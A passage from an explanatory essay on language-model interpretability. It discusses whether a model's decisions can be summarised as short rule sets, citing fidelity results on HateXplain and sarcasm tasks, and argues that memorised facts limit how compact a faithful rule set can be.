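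The other explanation is that the function is too complicated for a short description in any vocabulary. The experimental evidence for this is weaker. On HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts that the model sorts into three classes, using internal variables instead of words raised fidelity only from 65.3% to 66.0%. On sarcasm, fidelity with internal variables reached only 75%. Both tasks may need different variables, or more of them. The poor results in GPT-2's later layers are also ambiguous, because Friedman and colleagues think the features they started from may be partly responsible for them.

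The number of facts is a stronger argument. A feature for "French-speaking city" makes the rule for Anna's sentence very short, but only by moving the list of cities into the feature's definition. A reader who wants to know why the feature activated for Montreal still needs the list or has to trust the network that computes the feature. J-Miner's variables have the same problem, because a network with 800 million weights computes them.

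For a narrow task, vocabulary therefore seems to be the larger obstacle. A lender that uses a language model to sort complaints could reasonably hope for a short set of rules that usually gives the same answers. For a whole language model, better features could make each rule easier to read and remove a lot of repetition, but a faithful rule set would still have to contain, in some form, the facts that the model has memorised.
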